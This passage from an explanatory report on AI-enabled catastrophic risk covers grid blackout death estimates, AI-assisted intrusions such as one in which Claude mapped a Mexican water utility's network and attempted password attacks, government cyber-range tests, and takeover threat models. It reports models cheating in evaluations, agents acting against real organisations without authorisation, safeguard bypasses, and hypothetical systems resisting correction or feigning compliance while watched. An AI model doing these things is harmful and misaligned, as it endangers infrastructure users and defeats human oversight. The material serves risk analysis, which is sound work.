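*Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) tested similar attacks on a model of a large North American grid with more than 5,000 junctions. The study assumed that the attackers already controlled part of the demand, because it was testing the grid and not the security of the devices. Its model showed in more detail how protective equipment reacts. The attacks could split the grid and force it to disconnect some customers, but the protective equipment prevented a total blackout.

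The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because some customers lose power in both. They differ on whether the failure spreads further, which depends on how well a particular grid's protections work and how close to its limits it was running. The Iberian blackout is a warning against relying too much on those protections to contain a failure, since the grid collapsed even though load shedding worked as designed.

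In *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022), Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah accept that existing protections would defeat a crude attack but argue that an attacker who knows enough about the state of the grid could still destabilise it. They also point to car chargers, which draw much more power than most household appliances. Their conclusion depends on the attacker having that knowledge, which is a bigger assumption than it may seem.

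Solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, would let an attacker remove supply instead of adding demand. Data from two inverter manufacturers show that rooftop systems disconnected as the voltage rose before the Iberian blackout, and grid operators could neither see nor control most of those systems. The disconnections removed at most 317 MW of supply in the minute before the Granada transformer disconnected, so they contributed to the collapse but did not cause it alone. A deliberate attack could be larger, because some manufacturers can send commands to very many inverters at once.

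No one is known to have destabilised a grid through such devices. In 2019, an official at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory thought an attack was unlikely but might become more likely (Route Fifty, 2019). The number of chargers and solar systems has grown greatly since then. The same article describes a way of running power stations that would let a small test grid withstand a sudden 9 percent rise in demand. It would raise operating costs by about 6 percent, which few utilities would pay to guard against an attack with no known precedent.

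### Deaths in past blackouts

Official counts of blackout deaths mostly include people whose deaths were obviously linked to the blackout, such as those killed in a candle fire. To find the others, researchers calculate excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above what they would normally expect.

The best-known study covers the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada. It found about 90 excess deaths in New York City on 14 and 15 August, a 28 percent increase, according to *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*. Deaths from accidents more than doubled. Researchers suspect that stopped lifts and subways strained frail people and that ambulances took longer to arrive. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* notes that drinking-water pumps also stopped in buildings with more than six floors.

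The official death toll of the Iberian blackout is eight, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Half of them died because of substitutes for mains power, for example by inhaling generator fumes. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates 167 excess deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a range of 28 to 300. Most were among women aged 85 or over. The study found no clear excess in Portugal.

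*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated 147 extra deaths in Spain over the same three days, but with a range of −35 to 330, which includes zero. It reports this as a 4.2 percent increase, whereas Konstantinoudis and Riou report their 167 deaths as an increase of only 2.4 percent. The lower percentage looks like a mistake, because about 1,200 people die in Spain on an ordinary day, so 167 extra deaths in three days would be an increase of nearly 5 percent.

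Over the whole week, excess deaths in Spain were no longer distinguishable from zero. The blackout may have killed people who were already close to death, or normal variation in deaths over the four additional days may have hidden a small effect. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* reports that after Hurricane Irma hit Florida in 2017, deaths in nursing homes that lost power were about 25 percent higher in the first week but only about 10 percent higher over 30 days.

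Texas lost much of its power during a severe freeze in February 2021. The state officially counted 246 deaths, most of them from the cold, while an outside analysis of death records suggested about 700. In Puerto Rico, Hurricane Maria destroyed much of the grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about eleven months for power. The government first counted 64 deaths but later accepted a George Washington University estimate of 2,975 excess deaths up to February 2018.

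Dividing the deaths by person-days makes these events easier to compare. One person-day is one person without power for one day. New York had about eight million people, so counting both days of the study gives 16 million person-days, but the power was off for little more than one day, so 8 million is probably closer. The other figures are based on the assumption that 45 million people lost power for ten hours in Spain, ten million for three days in Texas, and 3.3 million for an average of 84 days in Puerto Rico.

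| Blackout | Deaths | Person-days | Deaths per million person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2003 | about 90 | 8 to 16 million | 6 to 11 |
| Spain, 2025 | 167 (28 to 300) | about 19 million | 9 (1.5 to 16) |
| Texas, 2021 | 246 to 700 | about 30 million | 8 to 23 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 2,975 | about 280 million | 11 |

The rates are close for such different events, but this is partly luck. The person-day figures are rough, and the deaths in Texas and Puerto Rico include people whom the cold or the storm would have killed even with the power on.

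### A hundred million people without power for a week

A hundred million people without power for a week would be 700 million person-days. At New York's rate:

- Counting two days: 90 / 16 = 5.6 deaths per million person-days, and 5.6 × 700 = about 3,900 deaths.
- Counting one day: 90 / 8 = 11.25, and 11.25 × 700 = about 7,900 deaths.

About 17,000 of every hundred million Americans die in an ordinary week, so the 28 percent increase would add about 4,800 deaths, which is similar to the earlier results. All these estimates are in the thousands, the second rung of the ladder.

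Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published a scenario of almost the same size in 2015. As Insurance Journal describes it, hackers black out 15 American states and Washington, D.C., leaving 93 million people without power. The economic damage ranges from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion, depending on the version. In the middle version, half the power returns within three days and 90 percent within three weeks. If power returns at an even pace between those points, the total is about 700 million person-days without power, so the same range of 3,900 to 7,900 deaths would apply. Lloyd's predicted that deaths would rise, but it wrote the scenario mainly to estimate losses for insurers, and it assumed that the attack succeeds.

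The death toll of such a blackout could be far outside this range, mainly because New York got its power back before its other supplies ran out. Water towers empty within a day or so if the pumps can't run, and sewage then backs up. Many American hospitals plan for about 96 hours on their own resources. After that they need diesel, and fuel depots and filling stations need electricity to pump it.

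The death rate would therefore probably jump after a few days. If it stayed at 5.6 for four days and was then ten times as high for the last three, about 19,000 people would die instead of 3,900. The factor of ten is invented, and nobody has good evidence for the right one.

The death toll also depends on the season. In winter, a blackout also cuts off heating from most gas boilers, because their pumps and controls need electricity. At the higher of the two Texas rates, a week-long winter blackout would kill about 16,000 people. New York's blackout came in August, and Spain's on a mild spring day. The evidence on heat is mixed. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite an 11 percent rise in deaths over three days after a typhoon cut power in Tokyo in 2019, but *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, which studied an outage in the same region, found little effect on mortality.

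Multiplying the death toll of a short blackout to estimate that of a longer one could also exaggerate the result. Some of the danger comes at the start, when traffic lights fail and people get stuck in lifts. The 2003 blackout led to about 800 lift rescues, but lifts that have already stopped don't trap more people on later days. Over time, neighbours and relief workers also find frail people, and the authorities can send the first power they restore to hospitals and waterworks.

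A week-long blackout of this size would kill 100,000 people if the death rate were about 143 per million person-days, which is 13 to 25 times New York's. None of the blackouts in the table had a rate near that, though a hard freeze combined with a failure of the water supply might conceivably cause one.

### The claim that most people would die

People discussing attacks on the grid often cite a much larger figure, that a year without electricity would kill 90 percent of Americans. It goes back to a July 2008 congressional hearing on electromagnetic pulse, the burst of radiation from a nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth, which could damage electronics across a continent.

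At the hearing, Representative Roscoe Bartlett described William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*, in which 90 percent of the population is dead a year after such an attack. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, who chaired a federal commission on the threat, replied that it was in the correct range. He reasoned that the country would have to live as a mostly rural economy, which might support about 30 million people.

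The figure comes from a novel, and the expert who endorsed it offered a rough comparison with the past, with no model of who would die or from what causes. The number of people who could live permanently without electricity also differs from the number who would survive a blackout, because during a blackout engineers make repairs, people move to places that have power, and other countries send food and fuel. An intrusion into computers also doesn't do the same damage as a nuclear explosion in space.

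Puerto Rico is the best available test. Excess deaths there were about 0.09 percent of the population, a thousandth of what the claim predicts, although the average household went roughly twelve weeks without power. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the island had help from a mainland with working ports, factories and power stations, and a whole continent without power for a year would have no such help. People can live only a few days without water, and cities hold limited stocks of food, so a total blackout lasting months without relief could kill a large share of the population.

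The weak point is the assumption that nothing would be repaired for so long. The mainland United States has three separate grids with more than 7,000 power plants, according to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*. A cascade that takes down one grid does not normally spread to the others. Attackers would have to bring down all three and keep them down for months while people worked to restart them. Even a partial recovery would save many lives, because pumping water and running hospitals take only a small part of a country's electricity.

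### What shortens a blackout

Restarting a dead grid is slow because most power stations need electricity for their own pumps and fans. A few, often hydroelectric ones, can start without outside power. Operators use these to power a small area, called an island, and add other stations and customers to it bit by bit. They have to keep supply and demand matched, and a small island has little inertia, so connecting one district too many can black out the whole island again. Operators then join the islands together.

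By 15:30, three hours after the collapse, Spain had eight islands running, which are sections of the grid restarted separately from the rest. Several attempts to start others failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. France and Morocco supplied power over their links with Spain. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at about 04:00, though the last Spanish customers waited until 11:00.

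The expert panel recommends that operators test their restart equipment realistically every three years and train with the power companies. It also recommends clear rules for reconnecting rooftop solar, because a sudden surge of uncontrolled generation can make an isolated section of the grid collapse. The recommendations are voluntary.

The Iberian grid restarted in fairly good conditions, with mild weather, working neighbouring grids and very little damaged equipment. After an attack, operators might not trust their screens, and they would want to check for intruders before reconnecting anything. The Ukrainian power companies restored power within hours in 2015 without their normal control systems, but a whole country might need days.

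Broken transformers could prolong a blackout far more. The largest weigh hundreds of tonnes, many are built to order, and utilities in recent years have often waited two years or more for delivery. Some American utilities therefore share a stock of spares. In a 2012 trial, engineers moved a set of specially designed emergency transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them working in under a week. Spares would help if an attack destroyed a few transformers, but no country stocks enough to replace hundreds. No cyberattack is publicly known to have destroyed a large transformer, and doing so would be difficult, largely because of protective relays.

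Crews can also operate substations by hand, as they did in Ukraine, but they need to talk to the control room, because closing a breaker at the wrong moment can undo the restart. In Spain and Portugal, the grid operators' voice systems kept working, but those of some local network companies and power plants failed, which slowed the restart. The panel recommends that operators and the most important plants have telephones that work for at least 24 hours without mains power or the public network. This is one of its cheaper recommendations, and it would help whether a fault or an attack causes the next blackout.

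## What AI adds to attacks on infrastructure

Intruders already use AI to find industrial equipment and write software to attack it, but in the best-documented cases their attacks have not broken a machine or cut off a service. Whether AI could lead to mass harm this way depends on which obstacles have kept attacks small until now and how far AI removes them.

### A blackout ten thousand times larger than Ukraine's

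The most direct study of this question is *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. It examines a single scenario, in which attackers use AI to cause $100 billion of economic damage by attacking the American grid. GovAI estimates that they would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, about ten thousand times the disruption caused by the largest recorded cyberattack on a grid.

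The 2015 attack in Ukraine gives a way to check the ratio:

- Ukraine: 225,000 × 6/24 of a day = about 56,000 person-days.
- The scenario: 100,000,000 × 7 days = 700 million person-days.
- Ratio: about 12,000.

The true ratio may be higher, because six hours was the longest anyone waited. It may also be lower, because sources disagree about whether the 225,000 were people or customers. *Modelling of the Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure as Cyber Physical Power Systems* (2023) gives the number as people, but American investigators counted customers, and a customer is often a whole household. At 2.5 people per household, the ratio falls to about 5,000. GovAI's figure is reasonable as a round number in either case.

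The cost of a blackout is less certain. GovAI's estimate works out at about $143 per person-day, while Lloyd's put the damage from a blackout of almost the same size at more than $243 billion. If Lloyd's was right, attackers could cause $100 billion in damage with less than half the disruption, though that would still be thousands of times the disruption in Ukraine.

Other researchers use "large" for something much smaller. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models an attack by one of the world's leading cyber powers on large critical infrastructure that cuts off about a million customers. The attackers want to cause billions of dollars of damage without making retaliation certain, so they have a reason to stop well short of GovAI's scenario.

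### Two ways to keep the power off for a week

GovAI considers two pathways. The attackers could physically damage critical grid equipment, or they could trigger a cascading blackout and then sustain it.

Damaged equipment stays broken after the intruder has gone, but attackers would have to defeat the protective relays at many sites. A cascading failure is easier to start, but the resulting blackout is hard to prolong. Spain's transmission grid was restored about sixteen hours after the 2025 blackout began, so attackers who wanted a week-long blackout would have to block the restart repeatedly while alert operators disconnected their computer networks and sent crews to work the breakers by hand.

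According to GovAI, neither pathway has a single narrow technical bottleneck. The main limit on attackers seems to be the operational capacity to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

The more sites an attacker targets, the more likely someone is to notice the intruder before the attack begins. Suppose, for illustration, that the staff at each site have a 2 percent chance of doing so. With ten sites, the intruder would go unnoticed everywhere 82 percent of the time (0.98¹⁰), but with a hundred sites, only 13 percent of the time. One discovery might not ruin the whole attack, but it could give the other utilities time to look for the same intruder.

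GovAI says that a blackout causing $10 billion of damage appears qualitatively easier to bring about. At the same cost per person-day, it would take 70 million person-days without power, or about 17 hours for a hundred million people. That is nearly twice as many people as the Iberian blackout affected, but only about as long as Spain's transmission grid took to restart, so attackers would hardly have to prolong the outage. GovAI therefore thinks the $10 billion figure may be more useful for deciding when an AI model is capable enough to need extra precautions.

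Attackers have caused that much damage before, though without a blackout. In 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya spread by itself between companies' Windows computers, so nobody had to coordinate attacks on each victim. It stopped the shipping company Maersk for a week, and BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* puts its cost at more than $10 billion. NotPetya is not known to have killed large numbers of people, so a threshold in dollars is a poor guide to deaths.

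### Which limits AI could loosen

AI's clearest potential contribution to attacks on infrastructure is skilled labour. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, argues that skilled labour is the main constraint on the number of attacks and that frontier AI is removing this constraint. If each plant took a week to study, one person would need 19 years to prepare attacks on a thousand plants, while a hundred copies of an AI agent working at the same speed would need ten weeks.

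Looking for exposed industrial equipment was already easy without AI, so AI would have to help with the later stages of an attack to make much difference. Between September and November 2025, the security company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices, aimed at 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries. According to Help Net Security, all the attempts to change data came from one machine.

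Those stages require knowledge of the physical process, which a model might supply, and coordination, which many copies of a model might provide. AI gives an attacker much less help against a relief valve or a crew that can restart a pump by hand.

AI also does little to reduce attackers' fear of retaliation. GovAI thinks the most capable states may already have the capacity for a $100 billion attack, and that the prospect of retaliation or escalation significantly constrains them outside active conflict. It is therefore unclear how making such an attack easier for them would affect the risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) raises the possibility that attackers could use AI to hide their identity, which would weaken that restraint. This seems less likely for an attack on a hundred million people than for a small one, because a government would investigate the large attack as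 thoroughly as it could and might retaliate on incomplete evidence.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that groups without a state behind them may be more willing to attack, since they are less accountable and have less to fear from retaliation. But they are also the furthest from being able to. GovAI expects that an AI system good enough to let a low-skilled group carry out the $100 billion attack would probably pose more serious risks in other domains, so it concludes that this scenario is a poor trigger for costly precautions designed specifically for it. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but it leaves the grid no safer if such a system arrives.

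States with moderate cyber ability that are already at war may gain the most from AI. They have fewer skilled people than the leading cyber powers, and the threat of retaliation deters them less when their enemy is already bombing them. They could also do serious harm while causing well under $100 billion in damage.

As of March 2026, the American grid had avoided a large-scale breach, according to *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026). A senior energy official told McDonnell that the grid's expansion to supply AI data centres was giving adversaries more to attack.

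### The water utility in Monterrey

The most detailed public case of AI in an attack on infrastructure is the intrusion at the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies and stole large amounts of data. The company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials and asked Dragos to examine the part about the utility.

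Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how the attacker divided the work between two commercial AI tools. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the software and did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and produced reports in Spanish. Dragos analysed more than 350 files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. The largest was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, which Claude kept revising as parts failed.

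The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and asked Claude to explore it. They had shown no previous interest in industrial equipment. Within hours, Claude found a server that connected the office network to the industrial side, identified it as a possible route to the water system's controls, and rated it an important target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation and tried to guess the server's password with a large automated attack.

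The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. The attacker stole a large amount of data and compromised an office network, but the attack didn't cut off anyone's water in Monterrey.

Dragos says the attacker used well-known methods that current models speed up, and that the models provided no new capability specific to industrial systems. It estimates that AI cut the time needed to write tools from days or weeks to hours. Nobody ran the same intrusion without AI for comparison, so the estimate rests on Dragos' experience of other intrusions. The company also says attackers have not yet shown the autonomous disruption of infrastructure that some public discussion describes. Dragos sells protection for industrial networks and would profit from more alarm, so this assessment is worth taking seriously.

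The head of another security company said in WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* that AI tools were lowering the barrier to entry "almost to zero", but in Monterrey a password still stopped the attacker. Help Net Security argues that such attacks have been rare because few attackers have the necessary knowledge, and that Claude supplied it by pointing out the server. That is partly right, because the attacker would probably have missed the server otherwise. But recognising a server that leads to the pumps is much easier than knowing how to wreck a pump, and the attacker never got far enough to need that harder knowledge.

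### The warning about Siemens controllers

The best evidence that attackers are aiming AI-written software at controllers themselves comes from *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, published on 19 August 2026 by the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA. The agencies warned that intruders were using AI to write scripts for attacking these widely used controllers, and were disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

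The agencies describe the activity as reconnaissance and capability development. The intruders read data from controllers and wrote data to them, possibly as a test or to prepare a later attack. The agencies judge that the intruders probably mean to cause physical effects eventually. The possible harms they list include damaged equipment and accidents that injure staff. They report no stopped plants or broken machines, and they don't say how many controllers the intruders reached.

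This distinction is easy to lose in retelling. The OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an entry that an AI system wrote for a database of incidents, states that the activity has already led to significant harm and disruption. The advisory reports no such harm or disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* is closer to the advisory, and describes mainly reconnaissance and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks".

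The agencies claim that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write working attack scripts for industrial equipment. They give no measurements, but the Monterrey case is consistent with this. The scripts rely on publicly known flaws and on controllers that owners have left exposed to the internet or poorly protected, and utilities mostly know how to fix these weaknesses.

Published accounts of the 2026 attacks that broke machinery, such as the one on the Israeli food producer, don't attribute the damage to AI. This is weak evidence that AI played no part, because investigators who see only the victim's computers often couldn't tell whether a person or a model wrote the software they find there. Gambit knew what Claude had done in Monterrey because it had the attacker's own files.

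### A simulated power plant

Tests can show what models are able to do before anyone uses them to attack a real utility. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and tells a model to attack them. The model starts with a foothold in the network, which contains a chain of weaknesses leading to the goal. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's office network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", imitates a power plant and has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

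In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It could not finish Cooling Tower, but AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from that failure because the model got stuck on the range's ordinary computer network rather than its industrial equipment.

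The warning was justified within weeks, when a newer version of the same model became the first to complete Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. But an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a high rate. At 30 percent, ten independent attempts would have a 97 percent chance of at least one success. AISI put the price of one full-length run on a range at about $85 for two slightly older Claude models, so ten would cost about $850.

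An attacker at a real plant would not get ten undisturbed attempts. AISI's test ranges have no defenders and no security software that responds to attacks, and the model is not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore says its results cannot show whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The results are more informative about poorly defended systems, which many water utilities have.

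AISI also tracks progress on shorter tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. In a year, the length would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the slower rate and 5.9 at the faster one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a lasting change. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so these tests can't show whether a model could spend a week learning how a plant works, as the intruder in Poland did.

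AISI had posted no newer result on Cooling Tower by 26 October 2026. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so some scores may overstate what the models can do. Agents in one of its cyber tests also acted against real organisations without authorisation, which is a problem of control as well as skill.

Later models are more capable in other tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, rates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability. OpenAI says that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

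*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the AI security testing company Irregular, reached a slightly more cautious conclusion. It found that Astra consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. A rural pumping station is neither "well-protected" by OpenAI's standard nor "fully hardened" by Irregular's, though the two standards may differ.

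To attack hundreds of sites at the same moment, an attacker needs to break into them beforehand and stay hidden until then. In Irregular's tests, Astra scored 100 percent on individual tasks that simulated attacks on networks, up from 94 percent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that tested avoiding detection, it scored 52 percent, up from 51. If that pattern holds outside the tests, AI is improving much faster at breaking in than at staying hidden.

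### Plans on paper

In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a study of whether AI models can plan attacks on water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that Frenos ran 16,980 tests on ten models. The tests consisted of 13,884 requests for a single decision, 2,520 requests for a complete attack plan, and 576 simulated runs. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 percent of attempts. Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the best non-American one did so in 36.2 percent of attempts and the best American one in 5.2 percent.

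The 90 percent figure refers to plans, none of which was used to attack a real plant. Frenos gave the models information about the systems, which a real attacker would have to collect first. The models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. Frenos says the study does not show that AI can choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction. The company withheld the models' names, which makes the results hard for others to check. Its business depends on utilities that worry about such attacks.

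The study still suggests that the best models know a good deal about industrial systems. But a novice who receives ten plans, nine of them workable, cannot easily tell which one is wrong except by trying it. Nearly two in three plans from the best open-weight model would fail. An expert could pick out the workable plans but needs them less.

The commercial models probably scored higher than the open-weight models because they were more capable. Yeni Şafak attributes the difference to gaps in their safeguards, which seems backwards, since a safeguard would make a model refuse and so lower its score.

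In 2025 an automated system completed 32 of 34 tasks and finished sixth in an industrial security competition organised by Dragos, according to *Dragos OT CTF 2025* by Alias Robotics, which makes the system. The system briefly led after about seven hours, but the best human teams overtook it. Contest tasks have known solutions and don't involve damaging real equipment, so the result is stronger evidence that the system can solve well-defined problems quickly than that it could damage a plant.

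### Whether defenders can use AI as well as attackers

Defenders can run the same models on their own systems before attackers do, and without having to hide. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in their own research platform. AISI also says that cyber defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws.

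*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a CNAS report, argues that AI may favour attackers. The strongest models need a lot of computing power to run, so defenders may be unable to afford to use them on every system they own, while an attacker only has to pay to use them against the part they choose to attack.

At current prices, the cost of computing doesn't look decisive for utilities. At $85 a run, testing each of the roughly 150,000 water and wastewater systems in the United States once would cost about $13 million in computing. The larger costs are in setting up the tests safely, reading the results and fixing the flaws they find. Some fixes need the manufacturer's approval or a pause in the plant's operation. AI can help both attackers and utilities find flaws faster, but an attacker can exploit a flaw the same day, while a utility needs longer to fix it.

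Small utilities could gain the most from AI in defence because they have the least money and expertise. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) makes this argument about small and medium-sized organisations, which run much of critical infrastructure. But a utility with two employees that has never changed a factory password is unlikely to adopt AI security tools early unless a contractor or a government sets them up.

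### Restricting access, and how long it helps

When a model is closed, meaning people can use it only through the company that developed it, the company can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests and ban users. OpenAI says that Astra is significantly better than its predecessor at resisting attempts to trick it into helping attackers, and that the company can make Astra more cautious with users flagged as high-risk.

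Such measures did not stop the attacker in Monterrey, who used commercial models for weeks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method of bypassing the safeguards on the best-defended systems. Safeguards probably deter casual attackers and make skilled ones easier to catch, since the company can see their requests, but they do not constrain a government that has its own models.

Access limits also don't cover open-weight models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can withdraw the model or monitor everyone who uses it, and users can often remove its refusal training. The protection that access limits give therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

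The results on The Last Ones show the gap in more detail. The figures for Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, and for the best closed models at that time come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

| Model | Weights | Completed runs out of 10 | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0 | 16 |
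| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Closed | 3 | 22 |
| Best American models, July 2026 | Closed | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | None reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 1 | 17 |

Kimi K3 came out a little over three months after Mythos Preview and could already finish the range, though less reliably. Its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. It was much weaker at the hardest part of a separate test, which asked models to use known flaws in a web browser to take full control of it. The best models succeeded in about 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

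If the 4-to-7-month gap also applied to Cooling Tower, an open-weight model would match the May 2026 result between September and December. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made, so open models could easily take longer.

AISI describes the gap of 4 to 7 months as time for defenders to prepare. That is useful to a software company that can send a fix to all its customers overnight, but staff at a small waterworks may not even have read the warning by then. Utilities have been much slower to act, and attackers were still finding factory passwords on water controllers 32 months after the Aliquippa attack.

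Limits on access also harm the countries and utilities they exclude. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that firms in a state cut off from the most advanced models lose defensive capability while the threat grows. A developer could reduce this harm by giving utilities and their contractors early access, although each additional user adds an account that an intruder could steal.

The most reliable defences work regardless of who has the better AI model. The official advice for the Siemens controllers, like the advice after the July water attacks, includes taking them off the internet. An AI-written script is useless to an attacker who cannot reach the controller, and in Monterrey an ordinary password precaution was enough.

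Utilities could also make themselves more vulnerable by using AI to run their plants. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that human operators are a barrier that attackers cannot hack, and that they help a system recover. If a utility replaced the workers who can run its plant by hand with an AI system on the same network, an intruder might be able to disable both the plant and its backup at once.

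## How these routes differ from a misaligned general intelligence

A misaligned general intelligence would pursue goals that nobody meant it to have. It could do far more harm than autonomous weapons or attacks on infrastructure, because it might kill everyone. But nobody has built one, and the case for worrying about it still rests mostly on argument.

### The argument in four steps

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Versions differ, but most of them have these steps:

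1. Developers build an AI system that is at least as capable as people at most tasks and can carry out long plans.
2. The system ends up with goals its developers did not intend.
3. Those goals give it reasons to gain power and resist correction.
4. People fail to stop it.

The second step comes from the way developers train AI. They reward behaviour they like rather than writing a goal into the system, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a developer trains a system to manage safety at a factory and rewards it whenever the number of reported accidents falls. The system might learn to prevent accidents or to reduce reports. As long as it can't suppress reports, both goals lead to the same actions, and the developer can't tell which one it has learned. The difference shows only once the system controls the reporting software.

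The third step doesn't assume that a system values power for its own sake, because money, computers and access help with almost any goal, and a system can't pursue its goal once somebody has switched it off or retrained it. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. But a system with a small task and a deadline gains little by seizing a power station, and even a system with ambitious goals has reason to try only if it is likely to succeed. Developers can also train systems to accept being switched off, though a system might learn to accept it only while someone is watching, which is the problem described in the second step.

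In the fourth step, people might notice too late, or the system might have copied itself beyond their reach. In a slower version, called "gradual disempowerment", people hand over one job after another to AI until they can no longer take back control.

The probabilities people assign to these steps don't come from measurement, and small disagreements about them compound because each step depends on the ones before it. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets 41 percent overall (0.8⁴). At 50 percent per step the total is about 6 percent, and at 20 percent it is 0.16 percent.

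### The three dangers side by side

| | Autonomous weapons | Attacks on infrastructure | Misaligned general intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who intends the harm | Whoever launches them, or nobody in a malfunction | The intruder, or nobody in a malfunction | The system, as a means to its goal; or nobody, if the harm is a side effect |
| Capability needed | Existing recognition software and a very large number of drones | Enough skilled people or AI agents to attack many sites at once | An AI system that matches people at most tasks and can evade their control |
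| What people have observed so far | Probably a handful of deaths from weapons that chose their own targets | Outages lasting hours, with no known deaths | Agents that exceeded their instructions, with no sign of lasting goals |
| How large the harm could be | Thousands of deaths from tens of thousands of weapons, and perhaps hundreds of thousands from millions | Thousands of deaths from a week-long blackout affecting 100 million people, and more if it lasted longer | Human extinction |
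| What could stop it | Air defences, short range, limits on mass production | Passwords, safety systems, staff who can run plants by hand | Better training and testing, monitoring, switching it off in time |

Of the three dangers, the one that could do the most harm has the least evidence behind it. They also differ in how much people can learn from failure. A utility that loses its pumps for two hours can change its passwords afterwards. As Grey and Segerie point out, nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe and install better safeguards, so some researchers want to prevent even unlikely ones.

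### How much of the argument is still speculative

The first step looks less speculative than it did a year ago. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

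That is far from a general intelligence, because human researchers still direct the work and the estimate concerns well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than a plan that takes months and meets opposition. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, and that METR's own staff disagreed about some of them.

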